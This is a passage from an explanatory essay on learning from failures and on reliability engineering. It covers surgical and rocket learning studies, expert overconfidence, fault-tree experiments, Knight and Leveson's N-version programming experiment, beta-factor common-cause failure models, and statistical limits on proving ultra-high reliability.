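A colleague's failure was therefore associated with about as much improvement as five of the surgeon's own successes. Successes were far more common than deaths, so their small effects added up, and more experience was on balance associated with better results. Surgeons also seemed to learn more from their own failures when their colleagues had failed more often.

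The result for colleagues' failures matters most here, but it is also one of the weakest statistically. If colleagues' failures had no effect, chance alone would produce a result that strong between 5% and 10% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%.

The rocket and surgery studies disagree about learning from one's own failures. Rocket organisations appeared to learn more from their failures than from their successes, while surgeons did worse after their own failures. KC and colleagues suggest that the results differ because one study looked at organisations and the other at individuals. An organisation can hold an inquiry, but a surgeon whose patient has died is tempted to blame bad luck or the patient's condition, which the surgeon cannot correct.

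Their explanation of why colleagues' failures help is harder to reconcile with the factory fire. They argue that people tend to blame another person's failure on what that person did, so a surgeon studies a colleague's mistake to avoid repeating it. The factory workers also blamed the people involved, but they concluded that they had nothing to learn because they considered themselves more careful. The response may depend on whether observers think they could have made the same mistake. Surgeons at one hospital perform the same operation on similar patients, so they can point to few differences, whereas the factory workers could point to a different country and a different model of machine. This is a guess, because the surgical data record deaths but not whom the surgeons blamed.

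### How random failures can look like lessons

Researchers who watch organisations at work tend to find much less learning than those who analyse records. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* contrasts the statistical studies with fieldwork by the management researcher Amy Edmondson. Executives told Edmondson that perhaps 2 to 5 percent of failures in their organisations deserved blame, but that 70 to 90 percent were treated as blameworthy. As a result, many failures go unreported and their lessons are lost.

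Part of the disagreement may come from a flaw in the usual statistical method, which can find learning where there is none. Suppose a rocket company never learns anything and its launches fail at random. Its first three launches succeed and the fourth fails. For those four launches, the number of earlier failures stays at zero while the number of earlier successes climbs from zero to three. Each later run of successes also ends in a failure, so among launches with the same number of earlier failures, the one that fails always has the most earlier successes. Success therefore appears to cause failure. But the company's true failure rate stays constant while both counts grow. The model can fit that constant rate only if earlier failures appear to make failure less likely, which looks like learning from failure.

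The paper tested the usual method of measuring learning from failure on 41,704 American liver transplants at 99 hospitals. With the real deaths, the method produced strong evidence that hospitals learned from failure. When the researchers assigned the deaths to patients at random, the apparent learning was about twice as large.

A safer method is to look only at recent cases. The researchers used data on about 111,600 transplants to test whether a patient's death within a day of one transplant made such a death less likely after the same hospital's next transplant. It was 0.74 percentage points more likely, on a base rate of a little over 1 percent, although the estimate is imprecise. They found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

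This weakens the rocket study in particular, because the flaw tends to produce that study's main finding. The airline study may have the same problem. It used the airline's age instead of a count of successes, but simulations using age gave a similar false result. Neither study is refuted, since the critics did not rerun either one and other details of the models may reduce the problem. The flaw is unlikely to have produced KC and colleagues' finding that surgeons did worse after their own failures, because it biases results in the opposite direction. Their result for failures by a surgeon's colleagues should also be less affected, because the flaw arises when researchers predict an outcome from earlier outcomes in the same series, and a colleague's patients are a different series.

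### What the counts leave out

Even a sound statistical result would not show who had learned what. Suppose two surgeons at a hospital lose patients, and the hospital responds by buying better equipment. A third surgeon's patients then survive more often, even if that surgeon paid no attention to the deaths. Similarly, after a plane crash, a regulator can order every airline to replace a faulty part, and an airline that considered the crash irrelevant will become safer anyway.

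Averages can also hide the firms that fit the pattern. If eight firms in ten tighten their checks after a rival's accident and two relax theirs, the industry still improves on average. None of these studies recorded whether anyone dismissed an accident. To find these firms, researchers would need to know how each firm responded to the news, and could then compare later failures at firms that dismissed the accident with those at firms that investigated it. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* recommends a comparison of this general kind, testing whether a particular management practice changes how much an organisation improves after failures.

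There seems to be no equivalent of the rocket or surgery research for cloud companies, though they would be a natural subject. A rocket that fails to reach orbit is hard to hide, and hospitals record every death, but a cloud company's outage may become public only if customers notice it or the company reports it. Researchers who count reported outages could therefore mistake a more honest company for a less reliable one.

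People probably learn something from the failures of others who do nearly the same work in the same place. The evidence for this comes mainly from one study of surgeons, by KC and colleagues. They also cite Kim and Miner (2007), who found that firms learned from other firms' near-failures.

### Deciding whether a difference matters

Safety specialists often treat ignoring outside accidents as a fault in itself. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide from a European association for safety and reliability, lists "self-centeredness", or poor learning from others, among the symptoms of an organisation that fails to learn. But a company that investigated every accident in its industry as if it were its own would have little time for other work, and some of those accidents would be irrelevant to it. For example, staff can reasonably ignore a fire that required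 a chemical their factory does not use.

A difference is a good reason to dismiss an accident elsewhere if it would have stopped one of the events that led to the accident. The Western experts who met in Vienna in 1986 could point to such a difference for one particular kind of accident, a runaway power surge like Chernobyl's. Being in another country matters only if something that varies between countries, such as a regulation or a type of equipment, would have stopped one of those events.

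A team can check this in three stages:

1. List the steps that led to the other organisation's accident.
2. For each step, name the part of your own system that would have stopped it.
3. Ask when someone last tested that part, under conditions like those in the accident.

Woods and colleagues describe the hazards and protections at the American plant in enough detail to reconstruct a plausible sequence of events and show what staff might have found if they had checked after the chemical fire abroad, though they do not say exactly how either fire started.

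| Possible step | Protection at the American plant | What a check could have found |
|---|---|---|
| Flammable chemical stays in the machine during maintenance | Detailed rules for tanks, pipes and valves | The rules stopped where the pipes entered the machine |
| Workers mistake one chemical line for another | Labels on the lines | The lines had labels outside the machine but not inside, where maintenance took place |
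| Workers do tasks in an unsafe order | Written checklists | Workers had to combine several procedures and work out the order themselves |
| A worker makes a slip and nobody notices | A second worker watches | At times the second worker was reading instructions from a screen or standing on the opposite side of the machine |
| The chemical burns and the fire spreads | Automatic detection and shut-off | This protection worked when the fire came |

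The table also shows which of the staff's reasons were good. The foreign location stopped none of the steps. The different model of machine would have mattered if it had, for example, emptied itself of chemicals before maintenance, but nothing suggests that it did. The different safety systems were an advantage at the last step and may have helped limit the damage to one machine. The staff had concluded that there would be no fire, but the safety systems justified concluding only that a fire would probably not spread.

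The first row contains the most useful finding. After the fire, a manager at the plant proposed extending the strict rules for handling the chemical to the machine, so workers would remove the chemical before starting maintenance. This would have made maintenance slower and more expensive, but with no chemical in the machine, mistakes at later steps could not have started this kind of fire.

People can use a protection regularly without testing it. Workers used the two-person system on most maintenance jobs, but if nobody made a serious slip, those jobs did not show whether the second person would catch one. A better test would apply fault injection to people on a small scale. In a rehearsal with no chemicals present, one worker would deliberately do something wrong, and a supervisor would see whether the other noticed.

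The wording of the steps matters too. If X's engineers had applied the procedure to the Amazon outage and written "Amazon's data centres fail" as a step, they could have answered that X did not depend on Amazon for its core systems. If they had written "a company that handles all our traffic fails", they would have had to consider Cloudflare. But a step can be too general to test. Taylor, Carhart and colleagues, in *Improving resilience to major safety events by analysing case studies*, compared twelve disasters in different industries and found that very different engineering failures had similar organisational and cultural causes. Those similarities may be important, but many companies that never have a disaster probably share them, and an engineer can't test a company's culture the way they can test a shut-off valve.

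The table in the worked example draws on what investigators learned after the American fire. The staff had only informal news and an incomplete report from abroad, so they would have had to ask the other plant for the missing steps. Nobody has compared teams that use this procedure with teams that do not, so there is no evidence yet that it prevents accidents.

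## Experiments on engineers' confidence and on separately built designs

A team that checks its own protections against another company's accident has to judge how likely each protection is to hold and whether its list of possible failures is complete. Experimenters have tested both judgements on problems where they could check the answers. They have also tested whether programs written by different people fail at different times, which matters to any firm that feels safer because it built its system differently from a rival's.

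### Seven experts and an embankment

In 1974 a team from MIT planned to make a highway embankment north of Boston collapse by piling earth on top until the clay beneath it failed. The embankment was 40 feet high and had stood on 120 feet of clay since 1968, according to *Undrained Deformation Behavior of Partially Consolidated Boston Blue Clay*. Seven leading geotechnical engineers, who specialise in how soil and rock carry loads, predicted how many extra feet of earth it would take. Each gave a best estimate and a range meant to have a 50 percent chance of containing the true figure. Hynes and Vanmarcke published the results in 1976, and Christian (2007) discusses them in detail in *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise*.

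The embankment failed after the team had added 18.7 feet. The experts' best estimates averaged 15.6 feet. Christian considers this good because collapse depends on the embankment's total height, which they misjudged by only about 5 percent. But none of their seven ranges contained 18.7 feet. If the experts had judged their own uncertainty well, three or four of the ranges would have.

The experts also gave a minimum and a maximum, but only three of those seven ranges contained the true figure. For some experts, the range from minimum to maximum was no wider than their 50 percent range, so those experts can't have meant the lowest and highest values they thought possible. Hynes and Vanmarcke concluded that words like "minimum" and "maximum" mean almost nothing without a probability.

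Members of the audience did better after much less work. Of the 26 who handed in estimates, 16 gave ranges that contained the true figure. Christian does not know why, but perhaps people who knew they were guessing gave wider ranges.

All seven experts were predicting the behaviour of the same embankment, so their misses are not independent evidence. If the clay was stronger than anyone had reason to expect, that alone would have made all seven miss. A slide in Gregory Baecher's 2019 lecture *Putting Numbers on Geotechnical Judgement* labels the ranges "95% bounds", which would make seven misses out of seven very surprising. But Christian gives the figure as 50 percent, as does *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

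Experiments that did not involve the embankment also found that people give ranges that are too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that, across many kinds of people and questions, participants gave ranges they were 98 percent sure contained the true value. The true value fell outside those ranges 20 to 50 percent of the time, instead of the expected 2 percent. They add that the Reactor Safety Study, a large official assessment of American nuclear plants from 1975, set its ranges by the same procedure. Three years later, a review committee said it was "certain that the error bands are understated", though it could not say by how much.

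Baecher plotted 65 of his own predictions and found that he was overconfident, but he says engineers can learn to judge more accurately how sure they should be. He cites weather forecasters, who make the same kind of prediction repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. Designers of telephone networks or reactors may wait decades for that feedback.

### The odds of losing a Space Shuttle

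The physicist Richard Feynman found a much larger disagreement while serving on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he wrote that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at anything from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose one.

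The shuttles flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two of them, Challenger and Columbia. That is about one flight in 68, roughly in line with the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of losing at least two shuttles would have been about 39 percent, compared with about one in a million if the risk had been 1 in 100,000.

A range safety officer found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Without the early mistakes that any new rocket suffers, the failure rate for a mature rocket might be about 1 in 50, and with special care perhaps a little less than 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that because the shuttle did, its chance of success was necessarily very close to 1. Feynman found it unclear whether they meant that the shuttle was that safe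 or that it ought to be.

Engineers' own estimates varied widely, so it would be too simple to conclude that engineers judge risk well and managers don't. For the shuttle's main engines, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated a failure rate of 1 in 300, while those at the company that built the engines said 1 in 10,000. Neither shuttle loss came from a main engine, so the two accidents do not show who was closer. Feynman also collected his figures in conversation after the Challenger accident, which may have made people more pessimistic. However, most of the shuttle's flight record came later, with 110 more flights and one more loss after Challenger.

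According to Slovic and colleagues, dam builders seldom used the record of past failures. About 1 new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a new dam's probability of failure. After the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed engineers who had been absolutely certain that they had solved the many serious problems that came up during construction.

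Baecher advises against ever asking experts directly for the probability of a rare event. They are better at estimating a model's inputs, such as soil strength. Someone can then use the model to calculate the risk, though it covers only the failures that somebody thought to include.

### A car that will not start

Engineers often set out those failures in a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts with something going wrong and branches into its possible causes. In 1978, the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published an experiment on what happens when branches are missing, reprinted in 2012 as *Fault Trees*. Slovic and colleagues describe the experiment.

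College students saw a fault tree for a car that fails to start, with branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, mischief and "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start and estimated how many delays belonged to each branch. Two other groups did the same with trees from which the experimenters had removed three branches. The experimenters told everyone that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

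Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 percent of the delays under "all other problems" and another 39 percent under the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students whose tree lacked those three branches should therefore have put 46.8 percent under "all other problems", but they put only about twice as much there as the first group. They assigned the rest of that 46.8 percent, about 30 delays in every 100, to the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, which were the branches they could still see.

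Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to *availability*, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The word "battery" reminds a student of flat batteries, but "all other problems" suggests nothing in particular, so the student has to search memory for causes, and after finding one or two the category still feels small. The students all knew about ignition trouble but did not think of it while filling in the numbers.

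Some of the shift may have occurred because students put the missing causes under other branches, not because they forgot them. A student whose tree had no ignition branch could reasonably have put a bad spark plug under "other engine problems", which was still on the tree. But this cannot explain a result from a second study, in which people who saw a tree with missing branches also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, for any reason, than people who saw the full tree did.

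Fischhoff and colleagues repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years' experience on average and were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reported a later experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but still didn't allow fully for what was missing. Expertise probably helps, but relying on a short list of possible failures is still unsafe.

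The firm with three web servers might list its risks as a dead server, a full disk, a surge of visitors and "other". A manager reading that list will tend to give "other" too small a share of the risk, and may also think the site safer than it is. Reading about a rival's dead disk could plausibly narrow a team's attention, because it makes that one risk more vivid and adds nothing to "other", where the crash on 29 February belongs. The experiment did not involve a rival, so it did not test this effect.

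### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers who cannot list every fault might still protect a system by having several people build it separately, hoping they will not all make the same mistake. In software, this is called *N-version programming*, and it involves several programmers or teams writing a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings, and Swedish railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg.

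Some of the method's supporters saw it as a reason to test less. Algirdas Avižienis of UCLA, who helped originate the method, suggested in 1984 that combining versions that had not gone through the usual testing might cut costs and make the result more reliable. Others argued that a company could test two versions just by checking that they agreed. One proposal was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists. These ideas all depended on the versions failing independently.

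Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to examine simulated radar echoes and decide whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from one specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clear of ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

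Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs, using up to fifteen computers over several months of 1984. They checked the answers against another program that had already run on several million cases. Each test required 241 results, and a program failed the test if it got any of them wrong.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1 percent of tests. But programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The right-hand column below gives the numbers expected under independence, based on each program's failure rate.

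| In one million tests | What happened | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more programs failed on the same test | 1,255 | About 126 |
| Three or more failed on the same test | 704 | Fewer than 1 |
| Wrong or missing majority, average group of three | About 40 | About 1 |

On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

The last row shows how much the extra versions reduced failures. An average program failed about 700 times in a million, and voting among three removed roughly 94 percent of those failures. An engineer who assumed the versions failed independently would have expected voting to remove more than 99.8 percent. Three versions were safer than one, but the system would have failed about forty times as often as the engineer had calculated.

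Several programmers independently made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent here, but computers round numbers, and in borderline cases the rounding changed the answer. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

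The common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher does not explain the overlap. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined the faults further in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* and found that some quite different faults, in unrelated parts of the program, still caused failures on the same input. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, and two designs can differ in every line and still have trouble with the same ones.

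### The argument over the result

Avižienis and three of his former students disputed the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson eventually answered them publicly in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the objections one by one. Knight and Leveson selected the quotations, and the critics might have chosen different ones.

The critics said that the experiment had measured classroom work, not N-version programming as UCLA practised it, with strict rules for development, testing and communication. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition of the method and that their programs were better than UCLA's. Their programs failed on average 7 times in 10,000, whereas those in one UCLA experiment failed on average 27 times in 100. They conceded that the comparison may be unfair, because the UCLA tests may have included deliberately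 difficult cases. The critics also thought that 200 entry tests were far too few. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their own programs, and that a longer set would have removed some of the faults that the experiment was meant to study.

UCLA's own later study seemed to give a better result. Six teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages, and the 82 faults they removed before acceptance included only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson objected that the study counted matching mistakes rather than the simultaneous failures that defeat a vote. They also noted that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, so the six programs were nearly the same design in different languages. In their own experiment, the specification had left the method to the programmer.

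Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that a vote has not failed if most versions are wrong in different ways, because the system can detect that they disagree. Knight and Leveson answered that a program has also failed if it gives no answer when one is needed. Joseph's point is stronger for systems that can stop safely. The Swedish signals turned red when the two programs disagreed, which stopped the trains but kept them safe. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so shutting down a function is safe only if the crew can manage without it.

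A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA, which included John Kelly, one of the critics, ran another experiment with 20 programs from four universities. By Knight and Leveson's account, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reached the same conclusion they had, that the programs did not fail independently. The critics may still have been right that a stricter process would lead to fewer shared failures, but they had no experiment comparing stricter and looser processes. An experiment by Shimeall and Leveson also suggested that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that make versions fail together, probably because people who write tests overlook the same awkward cases as people who write programs.

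Knight and Leveson's claim was narrower than many people remember. They said that failures were not independent for one particular problem, that the result might not extend to others, and that N-version programming could still be useful. Their programs were short, at most about a thousand lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. However, one programmer had more than ten years of experience, and that person's program shared failures with one written by a student who had none. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the levels of reliability the most critical software needs.

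Whether separately written programs share the same mistakes has become a practical question again now that AI can write programs cheaply. Three versions used to cost about three times as much as one, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with generating many versions from one specification. Those versions will help only to the extent that AI models make different mistakes from one another.

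### What programmers think of their own work

Knight and Leveson also asked the students how reliable they thought their programs were, and 21 answered. Their median estimate was 95 percent. Even the worst program achieved 99 percent, and 15 of the 21 guessed lower than that, so on this measure most of them underestimated their programs.

But if students took "reliable" to mean "free of mistakes", the same answers look overconfident. Their guesses averaged 93 percent, while only 6 of the 27 programs (22 percent) got through the million tests without a failure. As with the geotechnical engineers' "minimum" and "maximum", the answers are hard to judge without knowing how people understood the question. A firm that asks its engineers how confident they are in a design has the same problem unless it specifies the failure, conditions and period it means.

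Recent evidence on software engineers concerns their speed more than the reliability of what they build. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well. The programmers expected AI tools to shorten their tasks by 24 percent. The early-2025 tools made the tasks take 19 percent longer, but afterwards the programmers still believed the tools had reduced their time by 20 percent. If programmers can misjudge work they have just done by that much, their confidence about a failure they have never seen deserves some caution.

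None of these experiments tests whether looking down on a rival makes engineers check their own system less carefully. A fairly simple experiment could. Experimenters would put several defects into a system and randomly assign engineers to two groups to review it. Both groups would first read about another company's outage, and one group would also learn that the company used a different design. If that group stopped reviewing sooner or found fewer defects, the experimenters would have observed the drop in attention that the case histories don't show directly. They would still have to show that the effect lasts longer than an afternoon and that it persists in a firm where customers, managers and auditors also influence what gets tested.

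## The mathematics of redundancy and of failure-free running

An extra copy of a part usually makes a system safer, and a long run without failures is usually a good sign. Both are easy to overestimate, and fairly simple arithmetic shows by how much.

### Parts in series and in parallel

Parts are *in series* if the system needs all of them. Suppose each part fails with probability p over some period, and the failures are independent, meaning that one makes another neither more nor less likely. Then N parts in series all work with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 0.001, three parts all work 99.7 percent of the time, but a thousand parts all work only 37 percent of the time. Saltzer and Kaashoek point out that however small p is, a system with enough parts will fail too often to be useful.

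Parts are *in parallel* if the system needs only one of them to work. The system fails only when all N parts fail, which has probability pᴺ if each part fails independently with probability p. For p = 0.001, that probability is one in a million with two parts and one in a billion with three.

A designer who uses the parallel formula has to check how many parts the system needs. The invented web site needs two of its three servers to handle an ordinary day's traffic. It stops if any two fail, and there are three such pairs, so the probability of an outage is about 3p², or three in a million. That is 3,000 times the probability for three parts in parallel. The load balancer is also in series with the servers. If it too fails with probability 0.001, it accounts for nearly all the risk, and a fourth server would make almost no difference.

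The figures change again once a part has failed. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, note that engineers almost always report reliability for a system with every part working. One of their examples has a main part and a backup made of two parts in series. If the three parts are equally reliable and fail independently, the system has 86 percent of its original expected life after losing one of the backup's parts, but 43 percent after losing the main part. An operator who records only that one part has failed would treat the two cases alike.

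All these results assume that the units fail independently. The probability that two units both fail is the probability that the first fails, multiplied by the probability that the second fails *given that the first has*. If the failures are independent, an engineer can use p for both probabilities. If whatever broke the first unit is certain to break the second, the second probability is 1 and the spare adds no protection.

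Assuming that redundant programs fail independently can cause a very large error in estimates of their reliability. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider three programs that vote once a second and each give a wrong answer once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that the vote goes wrong within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

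### The beta factor

In 1975 K. N. Fleming proposed a simple way to allow for shared failures. It divides each unit's failures into those that affect only that unit and those that affect all the copies at once. The *beta factor*, β, is the share that affect all the copies. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes this approach as perhaps the most common across industries.

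If two units each fail with probability 0.001 and β is 5 percent, the probability of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. Each unit also fails on its own with probability 0.00095, so the probability that both do so is about 0.0000009. The total probability that both units fail is therefore about 0.000051.

| Number of units | Probability that all fail, if independent | Probability that all fail, if β is 5% |
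|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 0.000051 |
| 3 | 0.000000001 | 0.000050 |

A system with two units is about fifty times more likely to fail than the independent calculation predicts, though still about twenty times less likely to fail than a single unit. Adding a third unit reduces the risk by less than 2 percent, whereas the independent calculation predicts a thousandfold reduction. In a reliability diagram, the shared cause is an extra box in series with the whole group of copies, so adding copies does not affect it.

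Reducing β helps much more. If the designers bring it down from 5 percent to 1 percent, the probability that both units fail drops to 0.000011, nearly five times lower. If they instead halve the failures that affect only one unit, each unit becomes almost twice as reliable, but the pair improves by barely 1 percent. β also rises to nearly 10 percent, because the number of shared failures stays the same while the total falls. A high β can therefore mean that the individual units are very good.

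The calculation probably understates the value of the third unit. As Rausand and Lundteigen point out, the model treats every shared cause as disabling all the copies, whereas a real flood might reach only two of three generators. Analysts with enough data can estimate separate probabilities that a failure event disables exactly two units, exactly three, and so on.

### How good the estimates of beta are

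Engineers get β from expert judgement, checklists or field records. Humphreys proposed a checklist in 1987 on which an assessor grades a system from worst to best on eight points, including the distance between the copies, their similarity and the training of staff. β ranges from 30 percent for a system with the worst grade on every point to 0.1 percent for one with the best grade on every point. Experts chose the points and their weights by judgement. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) adapts this method to software in nuclear control systems, where data are limited.

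The international safety standard IEC 61508 estimates β with a checklist of 37 questions, which gives values between 1 and 10 percent for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions are ambiguous and that the scores look arbitrary. A team can also improve one or two of its answers without changing β.

Field records suggest that the usual values are too low, at least in the oil and gas industry. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six installations and discussed the failures with staff. They proposed values between 11 and 20 percent, depending on the equipment, where an industry handbook from 2013 had given 5 to 7 percent. With a β of 12 percent, their figure for shutdown valves, the pair of units in the example would be about 120 times worse than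 calculated by assuming independence. The installations differed widely, and some had no shared failures in a given type of equipment, so an average value could be badly wrong for any one of them.

Data on shared failures are scarce because such failures are rare and operators often log failures one component at a time. Analysts therefore tend to know a lot about how often components fail and very little about how often they fail together, as *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) explains. American nuclear plants have some of the best records, but even they are recording fewer shared failures. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 164 shared-cause events from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020, of which two disabled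 every copy of a component. The decline is good for the plants but makes the estimates harder to update. Pooling different equipment to get more data introduces another error, because the values for pumps, valves and strainers differ drastically.

### Taking an inventory of what the copies share

A team can look for shared causes directly without knowing β. In a *dependency inventory*, it lists everything each copy needs in order to start, run and recover, and looks for entries that appear under every copy. The three web servers might share the following:

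| Shared item | How it could stop all three servers |
|---|---|
| Identical software | The same defect crashes each of them on 29 February |
| One source of configuration | A wrong setting reaches them all within seconds |
| One control system | The program that starts and stops servers shuts them all down |
| One naming service, which looks up network addresses | The servers run but cannot find the database |
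| One team | The same misunderstanding affects every server the team sets up |
| One untested recovery procedure | The backup will not restore on any of them |

Nuclear analysts following guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly group components that share features such as manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and treat each group as likely to fail together.

Once the team has found an item that redundant copies share, it can give each copy its own or add the item to the fault tree as a separate cause. Rausand and Lundteigen's example is a pair of pressure sensors connected to a pipe through the same small opening. Solids could block the opening, or a technician could set both sensors wrongly, and each of these causes gets its own branch of the tree. β then has to cover only the shared causes that nobody has listed. Ma and colleagues recommend the same treatment for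 a digital control system that operates several pieces of equipment. Its failure would disable them all, but analysts can see that dependency in the design, so they do not need to estimate it as a percentage.

An inventory of dependencies is limited by what the team knows about its suppliers. Northwest Airlines could have listed its two communication links separately without knowing that they shared a conduit. The list also goes out of date whenever somebody moves a service or changes a supplier. And it misses shared weaknesses that are not dependencies, such as the trouble that Knight and Leveson's programs had with the same hard inputs.

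The list of parts also may not show that losing one server overloads the others. One widely cited definition of common-cause failure deliberately excludes such knock-on failures. Finding them requires load and capacity figures as well as the list.

Removing what the copies share can create new problems. If the firm runs different software on each server, its staff have three systems to learn and more chances to make a mistake during maintenance. Some industries avoid this kind of variety for that reason, even though it earns points on the IEC 61508 checklist.

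### The rule of three

A team that cannot calculate how reliable its system is may point to its record instead. Suppose a system has worked n times in a row, under the same conditions and with each trial independent of the others. If its true probability of failure is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible:

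(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n.

After 300 trials without a failure, a team can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. If the rate were higher, 300 straight successes would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. Statisticians call this bound, roughly three divided by the number of trials, the *rule of three*.

NASA had flown the space shuttle 24 times without losing one before the Challenger accident. By the rule of three, that record ruled out, with 95% confidence, only a loss rate worse than about 1 in 8. Supporting the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would have taken 300,000 flights without a loss. The rule also applies to running time. After a web site has run for a year without an outage, we can be 95% confident only that it averages fewer than three outages a year.

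A rival's outage is very weak evidence that a firm's own system is more reliable. Suppose both systems have run for three years and the only outage was the rival's. If the two were equally reliable, a single outage would still have happened to the rival half the time. The firm may still have good engineering reasons to think its design is better.

Even these modest bounds hold only if the future resembles the past. A year without a 29 February provides no evidence of how the servers will behave on that date, and Microsoft ran software with one defect for months before anything triggered it. Installing a new version of the software also weakens the record, because the failure-free running was observed on the old version.

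The same rule shows why β is hard to measure. To show with 95 percent confidence that β is below 5 percent, a firm would need to observe about 60 unit failures, none of them shared, which might take decades if its equipment is reliable.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems must meet far stricter targets than a web site. Aviation rules for civil airliners require fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, one system in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, supporting a claim to that rate takes three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy. Ten thousand copies could accumulate those hours in 34 years, if they all ran under realistic conditions.

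In 1993 two papers argued that no practical method of testing could close this gap for complex software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what somebody with no prior opinion of a program should believe after watching it run without failure for a time t₀. The probability that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

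After 1,000 clean hours, then, there is a 50 percent chance of another 1,000, but only a 0.1 percent chance of another million.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can expect it to run longer without failure. In the simplest version of the model, prior trust counts as extra failure-free hours. After a 1,000-hour test, the observer can give even odds of a million hours without failure only if that prior trust was worth 999,000 hours, so the test supplies one-thousandth of the support for the conclusion.

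Finding and fixing defects improves reliability less and less over time, because the defects that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In some large systems, about a third of the defects each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new defect that is worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the only way to be confident that a fix has not done this is to run the program for a long time again.

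Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, set a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure if one copy were tested, or 114 years if 10,000 were tested together. They note that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. They found an exception for systems that rarely have to act and that engineers can test quickly. If such a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is about 16 months. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so the exception does not apply to it.

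They also showed that redundancy does not solve the problem. Suppose each of three programs fails once in 100,000 hours, and 1 percent of those failures are shared. A test lasting 100 years would have about a 92 percent chance of showing no shared failure. An engineer who concluded that the programs were independent would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. No experiment of feasible length could show that programs are independent enough for a target this strict.

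### Replies from proof and from past success

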